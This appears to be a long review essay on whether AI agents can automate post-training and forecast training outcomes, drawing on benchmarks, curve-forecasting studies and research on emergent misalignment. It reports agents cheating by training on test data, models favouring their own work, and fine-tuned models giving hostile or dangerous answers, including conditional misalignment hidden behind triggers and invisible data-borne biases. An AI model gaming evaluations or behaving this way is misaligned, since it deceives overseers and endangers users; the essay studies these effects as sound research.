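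Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents cheat more, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. This is weak evidence for a general pattern, because the second-place agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no flags. Still, the problem persists in newer models. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 for their experiments but went back to Opus 4.6, because the newer models either gave very uneven results or contaminated their training data, for instance by training on the test data.

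When an agent trains a model on the test, that is worse for verification than a low score, because it invalidates the measurement that was supposed to show what the training did. *PostTrainBench* could detect this only because it had the agents' code and data, and its automated reviewer may have missed some cases.

### What happens to the model's other abilities

*PostTrainBench* tests each model only on the benchmark its agent was training it for. Ten hours of training on function calling will probably make a model worse at other things, as Rank and colleagues acknowledge, but the score would not reflect this. Three benchmarks from October 2026 deal with this problem in different ways.

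*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and coding at once. In each of five rounds, the agent searches a public website for training data, and a fixed procedure fine-tunes the model on the data the agent selects. After each round, the agent sees the model's scores in all five subjects and its individual answers, and can change its selection. The researchers then test the model on questions the agent never saw, which shows whether the model has become better at the subject or only at the visible test.

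The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised the hidden-test scores by an average of 2.3 percentage points across three base models. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised them by 0.6 points, and the third agent, CheetahClaw with a DeepSeek model, lowered them by 0.3. These figures are for the round in which each agent's model had its best visible scores.

The averages obscure large gains in some subjects and losses in others. Opus 5 raised the medicine score of one model, Ministral-3-3B, from 23.7% to 38.5% and its coding score by 12.6 points, but the model's mathematics score fell from 38.9% to 34.6%. Mathematics scores were lower after the final round than at the start in all nine combinations of agent and base model, and CheetahClaw lowered one model's score by at least 16 points. The agents saw the mathematics scores after every round and were supposed to improve all five subjects,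 but they could not find data that avoided the loss. In seven of the nine combinations, the visible average peaked before the last round.

*MMPostTrainBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a model that was harder to improve. Qwen3-Omni has 30 billion weights and handles images, sound and video. Its developer had already post-trained it, so fixing the format of its answers would probably help little. Six agents each made three attempts at each of eight tasks, with eight GPUs and up to 24 hours per attempt. Of the 48 average scores, one for each agent on each task, 52.1% were below the original model's score. The best agent gained only 0.73 points on average across the tasks.

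If the agents' training had only added noise, about half of the results would also have fallen below the original. Many of the changes were indeed only a fraction of a point, but a few losses look too big to be noise, such as the 11-point drop on one video benchmark after Gemini 3.8 Flash trained the model. Liu and colleagues also ran some of the submitted models on two tests from categories the agent had not been working on, and found losses there as well.

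The agents were also poor at choosing which of their own models to submit. Liu and colleagues later ran the hidden test on the candidates each agent had produced, and the best candidate beat the submitted one by up to 5.38 points. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the agent could not see the hidden scores and the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. But Claude Opus 4.8's submissions improved by up to 7.75 points when Liu and colleagues added a framework that stores past results and replaces the current best model only after a confirming test.

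The third benchmark sets limits on side effects in advance. In *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), agents edit a program that trains a small language model, and try to reduce one of nine costs, such as the training time or the number of weights. The model must still predict text almost as well as the original. For the number of weights, the full problem is:

*minimise the number of weights, subject to*

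- *prediction error below 1.05 bits per byte of text,*
- *no more than 239.1 million arithmetic operations per token in training,*
- *no more than 44.0 GiB of memory in training.*

Each search may use 100 experiments, each with up to ten minutes of training. The best searches using Claude Opus 5 cut the number of weights from 50.3 million to 13.2 million and the training time from 600 seconds to 210. Some of the ideas also worked outside the original searches. When Chen, Ge and colleagues let a new search combine them and trained the resulting model for an hour, it predicted text better than the reference model of about the same size.

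The limits on a search protect only the qualities they measure. One search cut the memory used by each user's request from 33,790 KiB to 1 KiB while staying within every limit. A model that stores so little about its prompt would probably do badly with long documents, but the test of prediction error might not reveal that.

All three benchmarks check for lost abilities or rising costs, but none tests whether the modified model has become more sycophantic or less honest. A change like the warmth fine-tuning described earlier, which left most exam scores unchanged but made models agree with false beliefs, could pass all three.

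### From fixed goals to open questions

AI companies also have their own tests. Anthropic gives every Claude model it releases code that trains a small AI model. Claude must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

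This is a huge improvement in eleven months, though it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its large models 52 times faster. The benchmark supplied the starting code for Claude to improve, and the model being trained was small. The results are also unusually easy to verify, because Claude can time the new code and the correctness checks will reject many bad edits. Claude therefore loses little by trying something that doesn't work.

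Another Anthropic study, from April 2026, gave Claude-powered agents much more freedom. The question was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with one another. The researchers measured success by the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

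*share recovered = (score with the method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would have recovered half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic uses in its products. The agents' changes worked very well on the small models, where the agents could measure them, but that success did not reliably predict whether the changes would work on a much larger model.

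Agents do much worse when nobody gives them a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to work on the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. They completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the human experts who reviewed the two resulting papers clearly rejected both. The agents misjudged what would count as publishable, responded unimaginatively to flaws in experimental designs and were bad at backing out of dead ends. A second model in a different scaffold failed in the same ways. Two papers are a tiny sample, but Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also answers no, based on early evidence from another benchmark, InnovationEval.

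### Trying and measuring

On nearly all the tasks that agents do well, they can check their score as they work. This lets an agent succeed by trying many changes and keeping the ones that help, even if it has little idea beforehand which ones will. Lim and colleagues analysed 1,338 *PostTrainBench* attempts and counted an average of 3.8 training runs and 13.8 evaluations per attempt.

In a set of runs with the human-written procedures, Yu and colleagues counted 111 times that the agent trained and evaluated a model. Only 7 of those produced an improvement that the agent kept. An agent with good foresight could presumably have skipped many of the other 104.

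Simple trial and error also performs well compared with more elaborate methods. One of the methods in *Auto-Research Arena* makes a single change, tests it, and keeps it if the target improves and the model stays within the limits. It came second overall with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ahead of several systems that coordinate teams of agents or maintain trees of hypotheses. The agent uses earlier results to propose the next change, but it never has to predict how large the effect will be.

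Foresight has some value in these benchmarks, because an agent has time for only a few training runs in ten hours. Claude Opus 4.5's first attempt at HumanEval would have taken almost 15 hours, and the agent lost about six of its ten hours on it. It could have worked out the run's length early on from the number of steps completed, without knowing how the data would affect the model.

Agents seem to use little foresight in choosing a general approach, either. Lim and colleagues define a strategy as a choice of training method, data source and training stages. The agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 transitions between training runs, or 2.1%. They usually changed details such as the learning rate or data format. Their initial strategy also depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code mostly began by updating all of a model's weights, while Codex mostly began with methods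 that train only a small number of them, and this difference held for every combination of base model and target benchmark. If the agents chose by predicting what would work, their choices would probably vary more with the task.

Lim and colleagues tested whether switching approaches would have improved the results, since sticking with one could be sensible when time is short. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a second agent that evaluated its models and suggested improvements. Opus adopted all 22 suggestions about details and none of the 21 that involved a new strategy. In one case it wrote a script for reinforcement learning, as suggested, but never ran it. When a person told the agent partway through a run to switch, the final score was up to 17.44 points higher than when the agent continued alone from the same point with the same remaining budget. The agent could carry out the better strategy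 but had failed to identify it as worth trying.

*Athanor* (2026), a system in which agents carry out post-training from start to finish for about $12,000, runs into a similar limit. Once the agents no longer struggle with the practical side of running experiments, their clearest remaining weakness is that their ideas are too alike. *Athanor* also anticipates that anyone with enough computing power and an automatic way to score the behaviour they want could have agents train a model for it. That would suit the company with the friendly chatbot if it cared only about friendliness. A score for friendliness is easy to write, but someone would write a score for agreeing with false beliefs only if they had already thought of that danger.

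A final score also can't show how much an agent understood. An agent that correctly predicted its third training run would work gets the same score as one that guessed and got the same result. To tell them apart, researchers would have to make the agent predict the result of each run beforehand and then grade its predictions.

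## Predicting whether a training change will improve performance

People were predicting the results of training runs long before AI agents could run the training themselves. Their most successful method is to find a pattern in small runs and extrapolate it to large ones, which works even without a theory of why the pattern holds.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for the loss that a training run will reach. Researchers fit it to the results of many smaller runs. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and arrived at this one:

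*loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28*

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow.

DeepMind's largest language model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99, so most of the possible improvement had to come from more data. A model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, would need about as much computing power to train, and the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues trained this model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a longer extrapolation,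 which accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

These predictions work because everything except the size stays roughly the same. The numbers in the formula apply only to one mixture of data, one network design and one training procedure. If an agent proposes a new learning-rate schedule, it can't use the old formula to predict whether the schedule will help. It could train a set of small models with the new schedule and fit a second formula, but then it is running experiments again. Agents are also not very good at choosing those experiments. Zhao and colleagues describe *SLDBench v2*, in which Meng and colleagues (2026) let agents choose which small runs to do. The resulting laws extrapolated worse than those agents fitted when given all the results upfront.

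Scaling laws also predict the average loss over all kinds of text, which is a poor guide to any single skill. On problems that need ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11%, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves about 60%. The loss might hardly differ between the two models. Some skills do follow a smooth curve, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of the HumanEval programming test. But on hindsight neglect, a task that tests whether a model can recognise a good bet that happened to lose, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

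### Forecasting the rest of a run

Researchers often start a run, watch its training curve for a while and stop it if it looks bad. Tea Leaves, the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues published in November 2026, measures whether language models can make the forecast that decision depends on. It contains 682 training runs from public logs. Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning account for 150 runs each, mostly from large, well-documented projects. The other 232 come from users of Hugging Face, a website where people share models.

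The forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's curve, the settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts of the training code. It then predicts the curve at eight later points. Zhao and colleagues score the forecast against the simplest possible alternative, which is to assume that the curve stays at its last observed value:

*skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast / average error of repeating the last value)*

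If repeating the last value gives an average error of 0.10 and the forecast has an average error of 0.034, the ratio is 0.34 and the skill is 0.66. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, repeating the last value has a skill of 0, and any worse forecast has a negative skill. The score for a group of runs uses the geometric mean of the ratios, so halving the error on one run and doubling it on another gives a skill of 0.

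In one example, the loss of a tiny one-layer model fell from 11.21 to 6.79 during the first fifth of training. Claude Opus 5 predicted that it would end at 4.98, and it ended at 5.14. Opus 5's average error over all eight points was 0.045, compared with 1.24 for repeating the last observed value. When Opus 5 saw the curve without the settings or the description, its error on this run was 0.58.

That run flatters the language models. Averaged over many runs, their lead depends on the kind of curve.

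| Type of run | Best language model (skill) | Best method without a language model (skill) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reward curves from reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Community runs | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The 0.62 is from LC-PFN, a curve fitter that uses only the curve, with no other information about the experiment. On pretraining runs alone, it ties with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best language model on loss curves overall. Forecasting a smooth loss curve well is therefore weak evidence that a model understands training, because the curve's shape already provides most of the answer.

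Reward curves record how well a model's attempts score during reinforcement learning. They are so noisy that it is hard to make a better forecast than repeating the last value. Language models seem to use their knowledge to forecast these curves. Opus 5's skill rose from 0.33 to 0.43 when it got the run's settings, description and code as well as the curve. On fine-tuning runs, though, the same kinds of information lowered its skill by 0.19.

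The low scores on community runs come largely from sparse, noisy logs. The curated logs had about 59 measurements for each of the ten points a forecaster sees, while the community logs had about seven. When Zhao and colleagues thinned the curated logs and added similar noise, they could account for most of the difference in scores.

No method reliably warned of failing runs. The best language models' AUROC of 0.73, mentioned earlier, applies just before a failure. It was only 0.61 to 0.67 when the failure was still a tenth of the run away. Zhao and colleagues also tested the models as live alarms, allowing one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The language models caught 36% of the failures, and a conventional statistical method caught 41%. A simple threshold did better, but only because it used the same measurement that had defined many of the failures.

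### More information helps more than more effort

GPT-5.6 Sol's error in predicting loss curves fell by 39% when it was shown the complete curves of three related runs. These came from a database of 1,726 runs and were never from the same set of experiments as the run being predicted. Three random runs cut the error by only about 3%. A database of 17 runs was nearly useless because it rarely contained a similar run. This fits how human researchers seem to work, since someone who has watched many similar runs has a good idea of how the next one will go.

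Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasters as agents that could run Python for up to twenty turns and, in one version, search for papers and code. This cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer. Opus 5's skill rose by up to 0.11 on fine-tuning runs and hardly at all on pretraining, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve on either. In a smaller pilot, the agents fitted curves and read the training code, but none revised a forecast after writing it down.

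Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, with 2 billion weights, on fewer than a thousand logged runs, and it matched Opus 5 at predicting loss curves. The training took about an hour on one GPU. The same method failed on reward curves. None of the trained models did better in the main test than assuming the reward would stay at its last observed value, and adding more public runs made their predictions worse.

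Another experiment suggests that the models are better at explaining a result than predicting it. When given two completed curves and two sets of settings, the strongest models matched them correctly 82% to 86% of the time. But when Zhao and colleagues matched them using the models' own forecasts, accuracy was close to chance.

These forecasts might already save some computing power. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten old pretraining sweeps, which are sets of runs that differ in a few settings. If a lab had used GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to pick one run per sweep at the 20% mark and stopped the rest, it would have ended up very close to the best result. Compared with keeping enough of the runs leading at that point to do equally well, this would have saved 33.5% of the training budget on one group of sweeps and 42.6% on the other. The forecasts saved nothing on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning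 sweeps, partly because the run that led at 20% often still led at the end.

### Thirty-six code changes

Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models of their own to test whether a model can predict the effect of a change before it appears in the curve. Each had 124 million weights and trained for 500 steps. Half the runs included the code change described earlier, which freezes the model's input table (the embeddings) at step 150. The forecasters saw only the first 100 steps, before the change took effect.

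The task was to predict which of two training runs would end with the lower loss, using 36 pairs of runs that differed only in a code change. Choosing the run that was ahead at step 100 was right 46% of the time, and language models given only the curves and settings did no better. When they also got a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both answered correctly for every pair. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol used the descriptions to forecast the size of the effect, predicting that the change would raise the final loss by 0.098. The actual increase was 0.116.

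This is fully an advance prediction, because the curve contained no clue to the answer. But the perfect score is much less impressive than it sounds, because the change made the final loss worse in every pair. A forecaster that assumed all changes are harmful would also have scored 36 out of 36.

Zhao and colleagues noticed this and trained another 72 models, in 36 pairs. In 18 pairs, one run froze the embeddings at step 150 and the other never did. In the other 18, both runs froze them at step 50 and one unfroze them at step 150, which improves performance. A forecaster that assumes all changes are harmful would be right on only half of these pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol again got all 36 right, and Opus 5 got 35. Both did about as well when the unchanged run also came with a description of a harmless edit, so they were responding to the content of the descriptions and not just to the presence of one.

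The second experiment rules out the simplest shortcut, but the test is still very narrow, covering one small model and one mechanism. The effects were also large, at least eleven times the random variation between otherwise identical runs. Anyone who knows what embeddings do could guess that a model learns less if it stops adjusting them early. The helpful change was rather artificial, since it only removed a handicap that the researchers had added. They had first tried eight changes to the normal setup, and none improved it enough.

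Some pairs in the first set of runs were harder to predict and have received less attention. They differed in the length of the cooldown, the last part of training, in which the learning rate falls. The longer cooldown lowered the final loss by only about 0.011 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 45% of the 33 pairs and Opus 5 on 73%. When GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two best forecasters, forecast the runs one at a time, it predicted that the longer cooldown would raise the loss by about 0.09. It got the direction wrong even though cooldowns are a standard technique with a large literature.

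Accuracy also depends on whether the model compares two runs directly or forecasts each one separately. Given the full training script instead of the description, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the right run in all 36 of the original code-change pairs when it compared the runs directly. When it forecast each run separately from the script, it predicted that freezing the embeddings would *lower* the loss by 0.059. An agent choosing between two versions of its training code should probably ask for a direct comparison.

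### Choosing between ideas before any run

An agent with a hundred proposals can't do a fifth of a training run for each one, so it needs forecasts that require no run. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can tell which of two research ideas will work better. It used pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, with the results removed from the descriptions. Each pair had been compared on at least three benchmarks, and the correct answer was the method that had done better on most of them.

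Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool that looked up related papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Training it to reason before answering removed the gain, probably because it learned from its own reasoning, which was often bad. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 on the same pairs raised its accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the dataset does not seem to contain a shortcut that any model can learn.

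Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs about language models. Five people with relevant experience judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the fine-tuned system. This is the paper's most quoted result, but with so few pairs, chance could explain a good part of the gap. The result does suggest that people are bad at this too. Even when Wen and colleagues picked the best judge for each topic after seeing the scores, that panel reached only 60%.

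Models often favour whichever idea comes first, so Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, once in each order, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that chose an idea arbitrarily but picked the same one in both orders would score 50%. Plain GPT-4.1's 52% is therefore not quite the same as guessing, although Wen and colleagues describe it that way. The human judges answered each question only once, so their chance level was 50%.

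*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used the same strict scoring on 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. The task was to predict which idea in each pair had scored higher on a particular benchmark. A fine-tuned model with only 8 billion weights was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning.

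The small model's advantage disappeared on less familiar material. On 705 pairs from outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with results from 2024 or later, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. These pairs may also have been harder, because Mule and colleagues had not sorted them by the size of the difference, as they had in the main test. Still, the main test drew its ideas from the same years and fields as the training data, so the model's 77.1% score there is better evidence that it can fill gaps in a known literature than that it can predict new results. Mule and colleagues also trained versions of the model to explain their answers, and some gave poor reasons, such as calling one idea "more recent" when neither description had a date.

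### Forecasts inside a working agent

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' predictions about programs with the results of running them. The study used 895 programs that agents had written for 26 machine learning competitions from MLE-bench. Given the code for two programs and a report on the data, a model predicted which would score higher. Across 18,438 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time.

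Running both programs and comparing their scores on held-out data predicted the final winner only 72.2% of the time, because a program can do well on one sample of data and worse on another. DeepSeek's forecast was right 61.5% of the time and took seconds instead of hours. It improved on a coin toss by about half as much as running the programs did (11.5 points versus 22.2).

More than half of the forecast's advantage over guessing came from the code alone. On a smaller set of pairs, DeepSeek was right 56.7% of the time with only the code and 61.3% when it also had the report on the data. A report about the wrong dataset added nothing. Accuracy in the Qwen family rose until about 30 billion weights, then stayed flat up to a trillion. DeepSeek also had trouble with more than two candidates, picking the best of five programs 31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

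Zheng and colleagues built this forecaster into an agent called ForeAgent. At each step, ForeAgent writes ten possible improvements, compares them in pairs, acts only on comparisons it is at least 70% confident about, and runs the winner. On five scientific tasks, it reached its best results in about a sixth of the time an otherwise similar agent needed, and it outperformed about 6% more of the human contestants. Five tasks are too few to estimate the speed-up precisely, and three of them were also among the 26 used to study the forecasts.

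A forecaster with 61.5% accuracy can help so much because ForeAgent uses prediction to decide what to test, which requires far less accuracy than using it to replace the tests. Suppose one in ten of an agent's proposals would improve its model, and the agent has time to try five. If it picks them at random, it has a 41% chance of trying at least one good proposal. If it picks only from proposals approved by a weak forecaster, which approves 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, about 14% of the approved proposals are good and the chance rises to 54%. The agent still runs every change before adopting it, so a wrong forecast can make it miss a good change but doesn't put a bad one into use.

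### Predicting a benchmark score

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tests predictions of the score itself, whereas the studies of idea pairs test predictions of which option is better. Its dataset, EvalCast (previously PRECOG), contains 2,290 descriptions of experiments in which researchers tested GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The forecaster reads a description of the test that omits its name and any results, then predicts the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

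GPT-5's forecasts were off by an average of 14.8 points for results published after its training data ended, compared with 23.0 for predicting the overall average every time. On a smaller set, seven doctoral students who tried 20 questions each were off by 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for predicting the average. When GPT-5 was more than 50% confident in a forecast about newly released results, its average error was 9.3 points.

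An error of 15 points is still too large for most decisions about training. In the *PostTrainBench* results described earlier, the best agent's average rose by 13 points between March and November, and many individual changes to a model raise its score by only one or two points. Park and colleagues also predict how an existing model will do on a new test, while a developer who wants to modify a model needs to know how the modified model will do on an existing test. Forecasts like theirs could help an agent choose which tests to run on a modified copy. They would be more trustworthy for that than for predicting the modification's effect, because GPT-5 was better at ranking parts of a benchmark by difficulty than at predicting exact scores.

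### Research judgement

Picking a good experiment also depends on judgement about which questions matter and which approaches are likely to work. Researchers often call this judgement taste. Taste is related to prediction, but most tests of it compare a model's answers with expert opinion instead of with experimental results.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, and the researchers estimated that a human would agree 77% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points, so these results don't show that models are getting worse at judging research proposals. But they also show no improvement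 like the enormous gains AI systems made in mathematics and programming during the same months.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested models on producing ideas instead of judging them. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers scientists published in 2026. The models found many of the same topics but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI ones closest to the real papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which makes it less likely that the models had found good directions that people had overlooked.

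Models can also be too lenient. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), LLaMA-3.3-70B accepted all the proposals that experts considered sound, but rejected only 5.4% of those they considered weak. When prompted to be more critical, it rejected 55.6% of the weak proposals but accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones. LLaMA-3.3-70B is an old model, but a filter that approves almost everything would be of little use to an agent with a hundred proposals, even if it approved all the good ones.

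Anthropic got a more favourable result when it compared the next step that Claude models suggested in a research project with the step a human researcher had taken. The models' suggestion was better in 51% to 64% of cases. However, Anthropic had chosen moments when the human had made a mistake, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of being better. The comparison shows that the models can often avoid a human's error, but not how often they would have made errors where the human did not.

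For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference is especially bad for a system judging its own proposed modifications, because every candidate is its own work.

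### Leakage and untried designs

Any test that uses published results may partly measure memory, because a model that has read a paper can recall which method won instead of predicting it. Search tools add to the problem by letting the model look up the paper. When Park and colleagues first let GPT-5 search the web, it could identify about 70% of the papers that contained the answers, so they replaced the search tool with a more restricted one.

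Memory of particular results can't explain most of the models' success. In Wen and colleagues' study, each test pair included at least one idea from after GPT-4.1's training data ended. In Park and colleagues' study, GPT-5's error was 14.7 points for results from before its cut-off date and 14.8 points for later ones. Park and colleagues also collected 79 results as soon as the papers appeared, before search engines had indexed them, and GPT-5 was off by 15.0 points on these without search.

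A less obvious form of leakage comes from what researchers choose to publish. Papers usually present a new method that beats older ones, so a forecaster could do well by guessing which idea is the new one. Wen and colleagues found that their system did about equally well when the older idea had won. They also used a language model to come up with 289 other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised methods. The system was right 81% of the time when the average shortcut pointed to the correct answer and 69% when it pointed to the wrong one, so the shortcuts may explain some of its accuracy, but much less than all of it.

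The remaining selection effect is harder to remove. Most ideas that fail never appear in a paper, but an agent that generates its own proposals will produce many of them. The agent also needs to know whether a proposal would improve on the current system, and the better of two proposals may still be worse than making no change. Wen and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to this situation. It tested whether their fine-tuned system could predict which unpublished ideas would beat an existing baseline. About half of the ideas came from an AI agent, and all were ideas that researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. The system got 21 out of 33 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

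The programs that Zheng and colleagues used were also new, since agents had written them for the study. But they addressed well-known competitions, and most combined standard methods. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues tested their forecasters on 129 runs that people started after the benchmark was complete, and they did slightly better than before. Most of these new runs, however, were probably variations on common designs.

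There is little evidence on whether models can forecast the effects of designs that nobody has tried. The frozen embeddings come closest to such a design, since few people would train a model that way, but their effect was large and easy to reason about. Improvements to a well-tuned system are usually small, and small effects take many runs to measure. In the second set of 72 runs, Zhao and colleagues assumed that the final loss varies by about 0.0087 from one random seed to another. With that much variation, a developer would need about 24 runs with a change and 24 without it to be reasonably sure that it lowers the loss by 0.005. Ranking such changes in advance would save a lot of computing power, but GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance on the cooldown pairs, which are the nearest thing to a test of that ability.

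## Predicting how training data will change a model's behaviour

The company with the friendly chatbot knows what its thousand rows contain, but it needs to know what else the model will learn from them. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly found that models learn things nobody had noticed in the training data.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which gave the effect its name. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention to the user (The Decoder, *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*). Afterwards the models sometimes gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) also lists answers that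 told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. In the original tests, neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material. The change seemed to depend on what the code implied about the assistant, since an assistant that secretly gives people insecure code may well be bad in other ways too.

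Someone could have reasoned like this beforehand, but few people did. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to the announcement reprinted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *On Emergent Misalignment* records that Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors, pointed to this survey when people on Twitter called the finding obvious. The answers can't be given a Brier score because the survey asked for ratings of surprise, not probabilities. The survey was also easier than normal forecasting in one respect, because the researchers only had to recognise the right outcome on a list, while a forecaster usually has to think of it first.

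The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the well-known rate of about 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards for their interesting answers. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions they had registered in advance.

Data without any malicious content can have a similar effect, so a forecaster that looks only for harmful examples would miss it. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in this field, reports fine-tuning one model on unusual aesthetic preferences and another on scatological ones. A judge model rated 5.88% of the first model's coherent answers and 4.52% of the second's as misaligned. Another team had measured 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code.

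### Traits that are invisible in the data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect that is even harder to foresee, which they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes lists that contain only numbers. A "student" model trains on the lists and becomes fonder of owls. This happens when the teacher and student started from the same weights. The same data can therefore change one model but not another, so reading the data isn't enough to predict the result.

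In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-14B on 8,747 examples that seemed to have nothing to do with Ronald Reagan. The model named Reagan as its favourite leader 9.4% of the time before training and 98.4% of the time afterwards. A keyword search and GPT-4o both failed to find the bias in the data, partly because people and language models had already removed any rows that looked related to Reagan. But a careful developer would filter the data in the same way and then assume they were safe.

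### The same rows in different company

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) that mixing bad training rows with many good ones can hide the resulting misalignment instead of preventing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user wrote "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

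Training on insecure code had the same effect. GPT-4o trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But with only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% when the instructions were to format answers as a Python string, which resembled the training data. Later training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove the effect either. Models trained on insecure code for teaching had looked safe in 2025, but GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers after this training if the prompt included a statement that the task was for educational purposes.

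A forecast that such a model would behave well on the standard questions would have been correct but dangerously misleading. A useful forecast has to specify which situations it covers, and which situations are important may depend on a detail of the training data that nobody thought was relevant.

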